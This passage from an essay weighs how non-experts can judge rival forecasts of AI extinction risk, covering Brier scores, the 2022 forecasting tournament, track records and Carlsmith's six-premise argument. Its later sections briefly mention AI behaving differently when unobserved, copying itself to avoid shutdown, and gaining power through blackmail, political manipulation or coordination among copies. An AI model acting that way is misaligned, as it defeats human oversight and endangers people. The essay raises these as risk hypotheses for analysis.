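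The sceptics had also taken part in a tournament where people tried to persuade each other, and their estimates had stayed below 1%. Anyone persuaded there would not have qualified as a sceptic. This can't have excluded many people, because the tournament changed few minds, but it is another reason not to assume that a newcomer would react as the sceptics did.

The choice of participants could also have exaggerated the small convergence. People with unusually high or low estimates tend to give less extreme ones when asked again, just because chance made some of their first answers more extreme. With only 11 people in each group, a few such changes can move a group's median.

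The project's most important limit for the quarrel between builders and theorists is that most of the sceptics were professional-standard forecasters, not people who build AI. Their 80 hours count against the theory that sceptics remain calm only because nobody has explained the argument to them. The project did much less to test the charge against the concerned participants, since it gave them no training in machine learning. To test that charge, researchers could pay risk theorists who have never trained a model to spend 80 hours training some, then ask for their estimates again.

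## Track records and other independent signs of competence

A reader who has never trained a model, and who can't spend 80 hours on the arguments, still has to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably trust one of two rival experts over the other when he has no opinion of his own that he can use to judge them. Goldman, a philosopher, listed five sources of evidence:

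1. the arguments each expert gives
2. agreement from other experts
3. credentials and other experts' ratings
4. interests and biases
5. track records

People on both sides of the AI dispute would welcome a contest of arguments, but a novice can't check many of the premises. He may notice that one expert answers every objection and her rival doesn't, and Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. But quick, smooth answers may only show that she is practiced at debating. Pinker refused to debate Alexander on stage for a similar reason.

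Counting experts is useful only if they don't copy each other. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, a thousand followers add nothing. If one expert already believes a claim, a second expert's agreement has this likelihood ratio:

P(she agrees, given that he believes it and it is true) ÷ P(she agrees, given that he believes it and it is false)

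If she agrees with him 80% of the time whether or not he is right, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and her agreement is no evidence that he is right. If she checks his reasoning, and would agree 80% of the time when he is right but only 40% of the time when he is wrong, the ratio is 2. Agreement among theorists who learned the argument from the same few books may be weaker evidence than one would expect from how many of them there are. The same may be true of engineers who trained in the same few laboratories.

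Credentials are a form of agreement too, since established members of a field award them to people who have mastered its methods and accept its basic claims. The parties disagree about which field's credentials matter here, and there is no degree in forecasting extinction. Citation counts are weak evidence about forecasts too. Bengio and Hinton, who are both worried, are among the most cited scientists alive, but other researchers cite their papers because the methods are useful. Goldman suggests that people trained by a proven expert deserve some of the same trust. This doesn't separate Hinton from LeCun, who worked in Hinton's group after his doctorate.

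As for interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Researchers reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A gap that large would justify trusting the company-sponsored studies much less. Nobody has measured a similar gap for AI risk, where both sides have something to gain.

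Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Almost nobody without training in astronomy can check this now, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't, and a novice can see this without learning any astronomy.

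Opponents can also agree to a test of this kind, because they can choose the questions and scoring before anyone knows the answers. They are much less likely to agree on whose credentials count or whose interests matter most.

### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the most common accuracy score for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

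In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and a group of experts had given it 8.6%. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the superforecasters got (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts got (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. Both did much worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. If the AI systems had failed, both groups would have scored below 0.01.

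One question is therefore a poor test, so forecasters are judged on their average score over many. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, reports in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that superforecasters average about 0.039 on questions taken from prediction markets. Someone who gives the correct answer a probability of 80% every time would score roughly the same.

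The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose you think something has a 30% chance of happening. You can expect a score of 0.21 if you say 30%, and a worse score of 0.25 if you say 10% to sound calm.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine expert knowledge with proven accuracy in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the tournament had four stages and that the organizers rewarded participants both for accurate predictions and for explanations that improved other people's predictions.

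Forecasters can't collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so the tournament's organizers mostly rewarded other things. Alexander's 2023 post *The Extinction Tournament* lists persuading other participants, predicting smaller disasters and guessing what other people would answer. The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

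The table's medians for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Its figures for AI are the Economist's, as reported in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse*.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
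| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The organizers had hoped that people would learn from each other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's view. This failure led the institute to organize its smaller eight-week project the following year.

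Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He couldn't get other superforecasters to look closely enough at recent progress in AI, which many of them suspected was hype. Others wrote that comment threads were a poor way to argue, or that they never got to know the mostly anonymous people on their team.

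McCluskey also noticed nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, so it wasn't a contest between people who build AI and people who theorize about it. He thought the organizers had chosen experts for having published something respectable on catastrophic risks. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. Selection could therefore account for some of the gap between the two groups.

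How the organizers asked the question could matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public put the probability of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") than in percentages. An employee of the institute said the size of this effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among superforecasters, who are used to thinking about probability, but the tournament didn't test this.

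### Who was more accurate

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts on those questions. Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

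Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three standard tests and at the Olympiad.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
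| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts have the better record on AI. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would make the four results about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters', but that greatly overstates the experts' lead because the results aren't independent. All four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than either group expected.

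The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' had been $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Different specialists may have made the climate and AI forecasts, but the pattern suggests another explanation for the experts' advantage on AI, which is that people who study a technology may tend to expect rapid progress in it, so their forecasts look good when progress is rapid.

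Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. This somewhat supports the sceptics' starting assumption in the eight-week project that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption worked well for most of the 38 questions but poorly for AI.

The institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy correlated with their estimates of existential risk, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to reveal a modest relationship, but neither the concerned nor the sceptics can say that the best forecasters in the tournament were on their side.

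### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger group every month, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute says the panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

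The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To qualify, a system would have to outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

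Those dates are decades away, but the panel also made a forecast that people could check almost at once. METR estimates the longest software tasks, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system can complete at least 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, both groups had probably underestimated AI progress again.

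The superforecasters also expected slower progress in AI than the experts did in 2022, but slightly faster progress in 2026. They gave 2028 as the year when AI would manage eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, while the experts gave 2030. The panel has different members from the tournament, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But superforecasters who answered the panel's question about AI's effect on society in both 2025 and 2026 raised their estimates about twice as much as the experts did. Willingness to revise forecasts is a good sign in a forecaster, though it also makes the superforecasters' 2022 figures a poor guide to what they think now.

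### A concerned group grades itself

The errors found in the tournament and the panel were mostly from expecting too little of AI. The forecast *AI 2027* is a useful comparison because it predicted a great deal and gave numbers. The forecasters' own review, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change predicted to take a year would take about 18 months.

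Their clearest overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. They expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase. They also expected one company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found the leading American companies within about two months of each other. They slightly underestimated OpenAI's annual revenue, predicting $18 billion when it was about $20 billion.

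People who grade their own predictions can choose the method and which version of a prediction to count, and here both choices matter a lot. The average over individual predictions was 75%, which would have looked better, but the forecasters rejected it because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they thought gave that subject too much weight. They also report that METR's measure of task length grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by one version of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error.

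They also judged most of their descriptions of events to be on pace, but those are easier to grade generously. They admit that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it.

The forecasters had placed a rapid climb to superintelligence in 2027. If progress continued at 65% of the pace they forecast, that climb would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expect growth in computing power to slow, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their estimates got later during 2025 and then slightly earlier by the summer of 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

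A forecast that overestimates the pace of progress by about 50% is wrong, but it may still be closer than the alternatives. The tournament's superforecasters gave an average probability of about 10% to the AI progress that happened. Ideally, a sceptical group would have published as many numbers for 2025 as *AI 2027* did, so that readers could compare the two scenarios directly.

AI Digest ran a forecasting survey for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes as roughly tracking the outlook of *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development. Ordinary participants expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. These opposite errors are another reason to separate tests of technical ability from measures of economic importance.

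### Individual hits and misses

Most arguments about track records concern famous people, and both sides can cite many examples. In January 2022, LeCun said that no model trained only on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. In March 2022, Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4 a year later.

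But Marcus also correctly predicted, before GPT-4 came out, that it would still make things up and that people wouldn't be able to rely on it. Brooks has graded his own dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel every year since 2018, and he was right that driverless taxis would spread slowly. Musk, by contrast, said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million of them on the road the next year.

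Sceptics about AI's usefulness had another success in 2025. A randomized trial by METR found that experienced software developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The *AI 2027* team cites the trial as one reason to watch such measurements closely, and has lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research.

Those concerned about AI risk also have a mixed record. In 2016, long before he worried about extinction, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, underestimated the pace of progress in an influential 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. She was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing power, but she assumed that algorithms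 would improve by about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. In a retrospective that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Alexander says this error threw off her whole estimate. He also credits a sceptical blogger called Nostalgebraist with seeing that her complicated model depended on one or two uncertain inputs, although Nostalgebraist was wrong about one of them.

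The best-known success on the concerned side is a 2021 blog post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*. The post, written before ChatGPT existed, described the next five years of AI in detail. *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". That praise comes from a colleague, but anyone can compare the post with what happened. The amount of detail also makes luck a less likely explanation. Goldman makes a similar point about doctors, who are much less likely to guess the right medicine from thousands than the right answer to a yes-or-no question.

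Such lists are unreliable because someone chose the entries after learning the answers. A person who gets 80 of 100 predictions right still leaves 20 failures for an opponent to quote, as Alexander quoted Pinker's. If 50 people publish detailed scenarios, people will remember the one that came closest.

A fairer method is to grade everything a person predicted in a given work. The forum post *Situational Awareness* (2026) does this for the main predictions in Aschenbrenner's essays of the same title. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong (that freely downloadable models would fade away), two as open and two as too early to grade. The post also lists the evidence that would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the standard later.

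### What a good record leaves open

Even a perfect record on benchmarks would mostly be evidence for the first step of the core argument, that developers will build very capable systems. Such evidence may have little effect on an estimate of extinction. After the tournament, the organizers asked the superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. So if their only mistake had been about how fast AI would advance, fully correcting it would still have left them well below the experts' 3%.

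The forecasts also cover different lengths of time. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next two years or less, mostly in politics and economics. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified them and helped run the tournament, has long doubted that anyone can forecast much further ahead. Someone can be good at predicting that a trend will last another year without having any special insight into what happens after it has lasted thirty years.

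Forecasts of extinction have a further problem, because only survivors can score them. If humanity is still here in 2100, the experts' 3% will have a Brier score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% will have a score of about 0.00001. The lower forecast always gets the better score if humanity survives, even if the real danger was 50%.

Survival would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' lower figure. Its probability is 99.62% on their view and 97% on the experts', so the likelihood ratio is 1.03. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.

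A large number of independent dangers would be much more informative. If forecasters had given 100 unrelated disasters a 3% chance each, having none happen would be about 14 times as likely with a true chance of 0.38% as with 3%. Having three happen would be about 37 times as likely with a true chance of 3% as with 0.38%. Insurers can learn about rare events this way because they cover thousands of houses.

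### Questions that people can score

One partial remedy is to score forecasts of events that would have to happen, or would probably happen, on the way to a disaster. The tournament's next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favour. If he hasn't, it will be only about 1.09 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour, so five more years without artificial general intelligence would hardly count against the experts.

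That question is still about how capable AI becomes, and the steps about goals and control are harder to score. A reader of the *AI 2027* grading pointed out that anyone can look up a benchmark score, but nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes wrong. Questions about behaviour that testers can observe would be better, such as the crux from the eight-week project about whether an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The concerned thought this far more likely than the sceptics did, so a positive result would strongly favour the concerned.

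It also helps to ask people what a result would mean before they see it. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much progress would speed up, and how society would change, given each of several hypothetical measurements of AI's ability to do AI research. Once people have recorded how a result would change their forecasts, they can't easily dismiss it afterwards, whether it is an alarming result for a sceptic or a reassuring one for someone concerned about AI risk.

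The institute has also tried rewarding people for predicting what other participants will say, since those answers are available immediately. In the tournament, the people who were best at this gave lower estimates of every kind of extinction. Sceptics could take that as support, but people with typical views may find it easier to guess what others think. The method would be more convincing if the people who did well at it in 2022 also turned out to be the most accurate about 2030.

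## Being a peer on one question and not on another

Peerhood can be question-relative, meaning that two people can be peers on one part of an argument but not on another. A forecaster with a good record on AI benchmarks, for example, may be no better than anyone else at judging whether people could stop a hostile machine. There may therefore be no single expert on AI risk. A virologist could defer to an engineer about neural networks while the engineer defers to her about pathogens, without either having to decide whether to trust the other about extinction as a whole.

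### What someone would need to know

Whether developers will build very capable systems is a question for machine learning researchers and forecasters. Researchers know which tasks are hard for current methods, and forecasters know how often trends continue or stall. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigns a probability to each premise of the case for worry and invites readers with different forecasts to replace his probability that developers will build such systems.

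Whether AI systems will pursue goals depends partly on economics. Carlsmith expects companies to want systems that plan, but he allows that collections of specialized tools might do the same work without planning. An economist can estimate what customers would pay for a system that plans, but she needs an engineer to tell her whether the tools would do the job as well.

People who run alignment experiments are closest to the question of whether those goals will be the wrong ones. For example, they can train a model not to seek power where testers can see it, then check what it does when it seems to think nobody is watching. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates several of Carlsmith's premises as claims that evidence can bear on. One is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in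 use. Testers can look for this knowledge in today's models. But even the best experimenter is partly guessing about much stronger systems.

Whether such systems would seek power is partly a question about the theory of agency, where decision theorists and philosophers have an advantage. Alex Turner's theorems and a formal model by Nate Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen belong to this subject. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such results. A mathematician can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but only someone who studies trained networks can say whether those networks satisfy the assumptions.

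The question of whether people would fail to stop the machines involves the most fields, and Marcus's complaint about missing knowledge applies mainly to this step. Carlsmith lists ways the machines could gain power, including paying or blackmailing people, steering politics, coordinating with copies of themselves, and using biological or nuclear weapons, and no specialist knows about all of these. He also points out that people have held back from some technologies, such as human cloning, and that accidents led countries like the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Historians and political scientists probably know more than engineers about how often societies show such restraint.

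### Where Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed

Carlsmith divides the case into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. These probabilities multiply to about 5%, though in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high probabilities, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

Open Philanthropy, where he worked, asked people to review a draft and published twelve of the reviews. It later paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters. The table shows some of the answers. "Alignment hard" means AI systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than systems that will but are still tempting to use. "Serious failures" means AI systems seeking power do more than $1 trillion of damage.

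| Reviewer | Capable systems | Incentives to build them | Alignment hard | Serious failures | Humanity loses power for good | This is a catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein, philosopher | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
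| David Wallace, philosopher | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

A reviewer's discipline did not predict their answers well. Levinstein, Wallace and Thorstad are all philosophers, but Levinstein's total is more than 500,000 times Thorstad's.

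The software engineer, who worked on an AI research team, was twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith about alignment. The engineer's total is low mainly because the engineer gave serious failures a 10% chance, out of optimism that people would notice early warnings and correct the problems. An anonymous academic computer scientist gave serious failures at least an 80% chance but a permanent loss of power far below 1%. Both practitioners were therefore most optimistic about how the world would cope with dangerous systems, and building such systems doesn't give anyone special knowledge of that.

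The superforecasters were not sceptical about the technology either. The product of their medians for the first three premises is 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but for the last three it is 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought alignment was harder than he did, so telling them they had underestimated its difficulty would be pointless.

Carlsmith moved only slightly towards them. He wasn't sure that their skill extends to distant questions. He was especially unwilling to defer on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because he considers that largely an ethical question.

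One funder chose the twelve reviewers, so their estimates are not a representative sample of any wider group. Carlsmith warns that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for concern about it. Many of the reviewers had probably seen his numbers before giving their own. Aschenbrenner's answers match them exactly on three premises, perhaps because he kept Carlsmith's figures where he had no strong view. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, avoided this problem by working through the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. He attributes the difference from Carlsmith's 5% mainly to his greater optimism about remedies.

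### Whether to average before or after multiplying

Suppose an argument has four steps, and Maya and Leo each give a probability for every step, assuming the earlier ones hold. Maya gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.30. Leo gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.012. A listener who considers them peers could average their conclusions and get 0.16. Or she could average their answers to each step, getting 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and multiply those to get 0.084, about half as much.

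She may instead think Leo is the better judge of step one and Maya of steps two and three. If she gives the better judge three quarters of the weight on those steps and weighs Leo and Maya equally on step four, her answers are 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and their product is 0.10.

Averaging the conclusions amounts to assuming that either Maya or Leo is right about every step, with equal chances. Averaging each step also allows for Maya being right about some steps and Leo about others. There are 16 ways to choose one person's estimate for each step, and 0.084 is the average of the 16 resulting products. Maya's 0.30 gets one-sixteenth of the weight in that average, compared with half when the listener averages the conclusions.

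The two methods also make different assumptions about what the listener would learn if the steps came true. Maya thought step one more likely than Leo did, so if it happens, a listener who trusted them equally should start to trust Maya more. The table shows the results if the listener keeps adjusting her trust this way.

| Step | Maya | Leo | Average with equal trust | Trust in Maya if the earlier steps happened | Average with adjusted trust |
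|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Two | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 64% | 0.66 |
| Three | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 78% | 0.61 |
| Four | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 89% | 0.56 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.084 | | 0.16 |

With adjusted trust, the product is the same 0.16 she gets by averaging the conclusions. The better method therefore depends on whether being right about one step is a sign of good judgement about the next. If the steps need quite different knowledge, such as virology and machine learning, it may be only a weak sign, and averaging step by step makes more sense.

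The order also affected the superforecasters' result. Their median overall estimate was 1%, but the product of their median estimates for the six premises was 0.2%.

People can also agree on a conclusion while disagreeing about nearly everything that leads to it. Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at about 2%, Wallace mainly because he doubted that capable systems were coming and the engineer mainly because serious failures seemed unlikely. Over the five premises they both answered, Wallace's figures multiply to 1.7% and the engineer's to 3.2%. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 7.7%, well above either result.

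Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, study methods that first combine opinions on the premises and then use the results to constrain the conclusion. They note that a consensus can be "spurious" if people don't agree on its basis. A reader who saw only the two totals of 2% might think the two experts confirmed each other.

### Objections to dividing the argument

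Someone's probabilities for all the steps may come from a single attitude. A person who distrusts abstract arguments will probably give low probabilities throughout, and then choosing a different expert for each step achieves little. Ten of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a probability for each of the first five premises, and Kokotajlo's was the highest or second highest on all five, which would be unlikely if his judgements were unrelated. But Wallace and the software engineer don't fit this pattern, since each gave the highest probability of the ten for at least one premise and the lowest for another.

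People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages, with at most a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had survived four. Two more stages at 50% would have left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Silver had probably pictured Trump in the last stages as the weak candidate he expected him to be, but only a strong candidate could have got that far. Trump also didn't need to survive the sixth stage, a fight at the party's convention, because he had already won enough delegates.

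Yudkowsky concludes that multiplying the probabilities of stages is "a doomed methodology" that nobody should use. Kokotajlo and Soares raised the same worry in their reviews of Carlsmith. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall estimate.

The choice of steps can favour either side. Many people hesitate to give any step a probability above about 80%. Ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, and twenty to about 1%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. Someone who is concerned can make disaster look likely by listing many routes to it, or many things that have to go right to avoid it. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. In his view, avoiding it requires a safe strategy for deploying the technology, a solution to alignment, and organizations that can manage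 both. Someone who gave each of three such requirements a 50% chance would get an 87.5% chance of ruin, while someone who gave 50% to each of three steps towards ruin would get 12.5%.

Carlsmith tried to guard against this by rewriting his argument with only three premises, and also as a list of ways things could turn out fine. He chose numbers that made every version come to about 5%, so the exercise couldn't reveal much, and he admits it probably doesn't do much to remove the bias. Soares answered the three-premise version and got 77%.

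Asking people only for a final number can hide how many things would have to go wrong. In a reply to a comment on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith wrote that he didn't see it as a solution to stop dividing claims into parts.

The weights for each step can be circular too. Maya might count alignment researchers as the experts on unintended goals, while Leo might count the engineers who ship products. Each is likely to prefer the group that shares their opinion. If Maya gives herself three quarters of the weight on every step, she gets 0.17, and if Leo does the same, he gets 0.036. Each weight therefore has to pass the same four tests as any other discount.

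Trusting different people on different steps can also produce a conclusion that none of them accepts. An engineer might be certain that alignment will be hard but that governments will step in, while a political scientist is certain that alignment will be easy but that governments will do nothing. Both are therefore certain that we will be safe. If a listener gives the engineer three quarters of the weight on alignment and the political scientist three quarters on governments, she will think there is a 25% chance that alignment will be easy and a 25% chance that governments will act. She must then put the chance that neither will protect us at 50% or more.

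Dietrich and List prove a general result about combining people's opinions on three or more logically independent premises. If the group's opinion of each premise depends only on people's opinions of that premise, and any certainty that everyone shares is always preserved, then each person must get the same weight on every premise. The theorem applies only loosely to a chain of conditional steps, but it means that anyone who varies the weights may have to overrule a unanimous group. The listener could be right to do so, because the engineer and the political scientist each base their confidence on their own amateur opinion of the other's field.

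### Accepting part of an opponent's view

Even an imperfect division of the argument can show two people which of their disagreements matter. Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 in *Situational Awareness* was far more aggressive than the 25% for 2070 in his review. Changing that 25% to 100% and nothing else would have raised his total only from 0.5% to 2%. Wallace's total is much more sensitive to his doubts about capable systems. His 10% looks low after the progress of the last few years, and replacing it with Carlsmith's 65% would have raised his total from about 2% to 11%.

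Thorstad's overall probability was about 1 in 5 million, mostly because he gave 0.1% to "alignment hard" and 0.5% to humanity losing power for good. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, the result would have been 0.7%, about 32,000 times as high, so a debate between them about when capable systems will arrive would be a waste of time.

Knowing where the two men differ also helps a reader decide how much to trust each of them. Thorstad has studied instrumental convergence closely, and his criticism of the arguments for it bears on the 0.1% estimate. A reader has good reason to take him seriously there, but weak arguments for a claim don't show that it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. His 0.5% estimate depends more on security, politics and military affairs, where a philosopher has no special advantage.

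Leo could likewise accept Maya's answers on steps two and three, where she is the better judge, and keep his own on the other two. His total would rise nearly fivefold, from 0.012 to 0.056. Similarly, an engineer who would never accept a risk theorist as his peer on extinction might accept her as the better judge of how agents with goals behave, and she might accept him as the better judge of what training does to a network. Both would then have to revise their totals.
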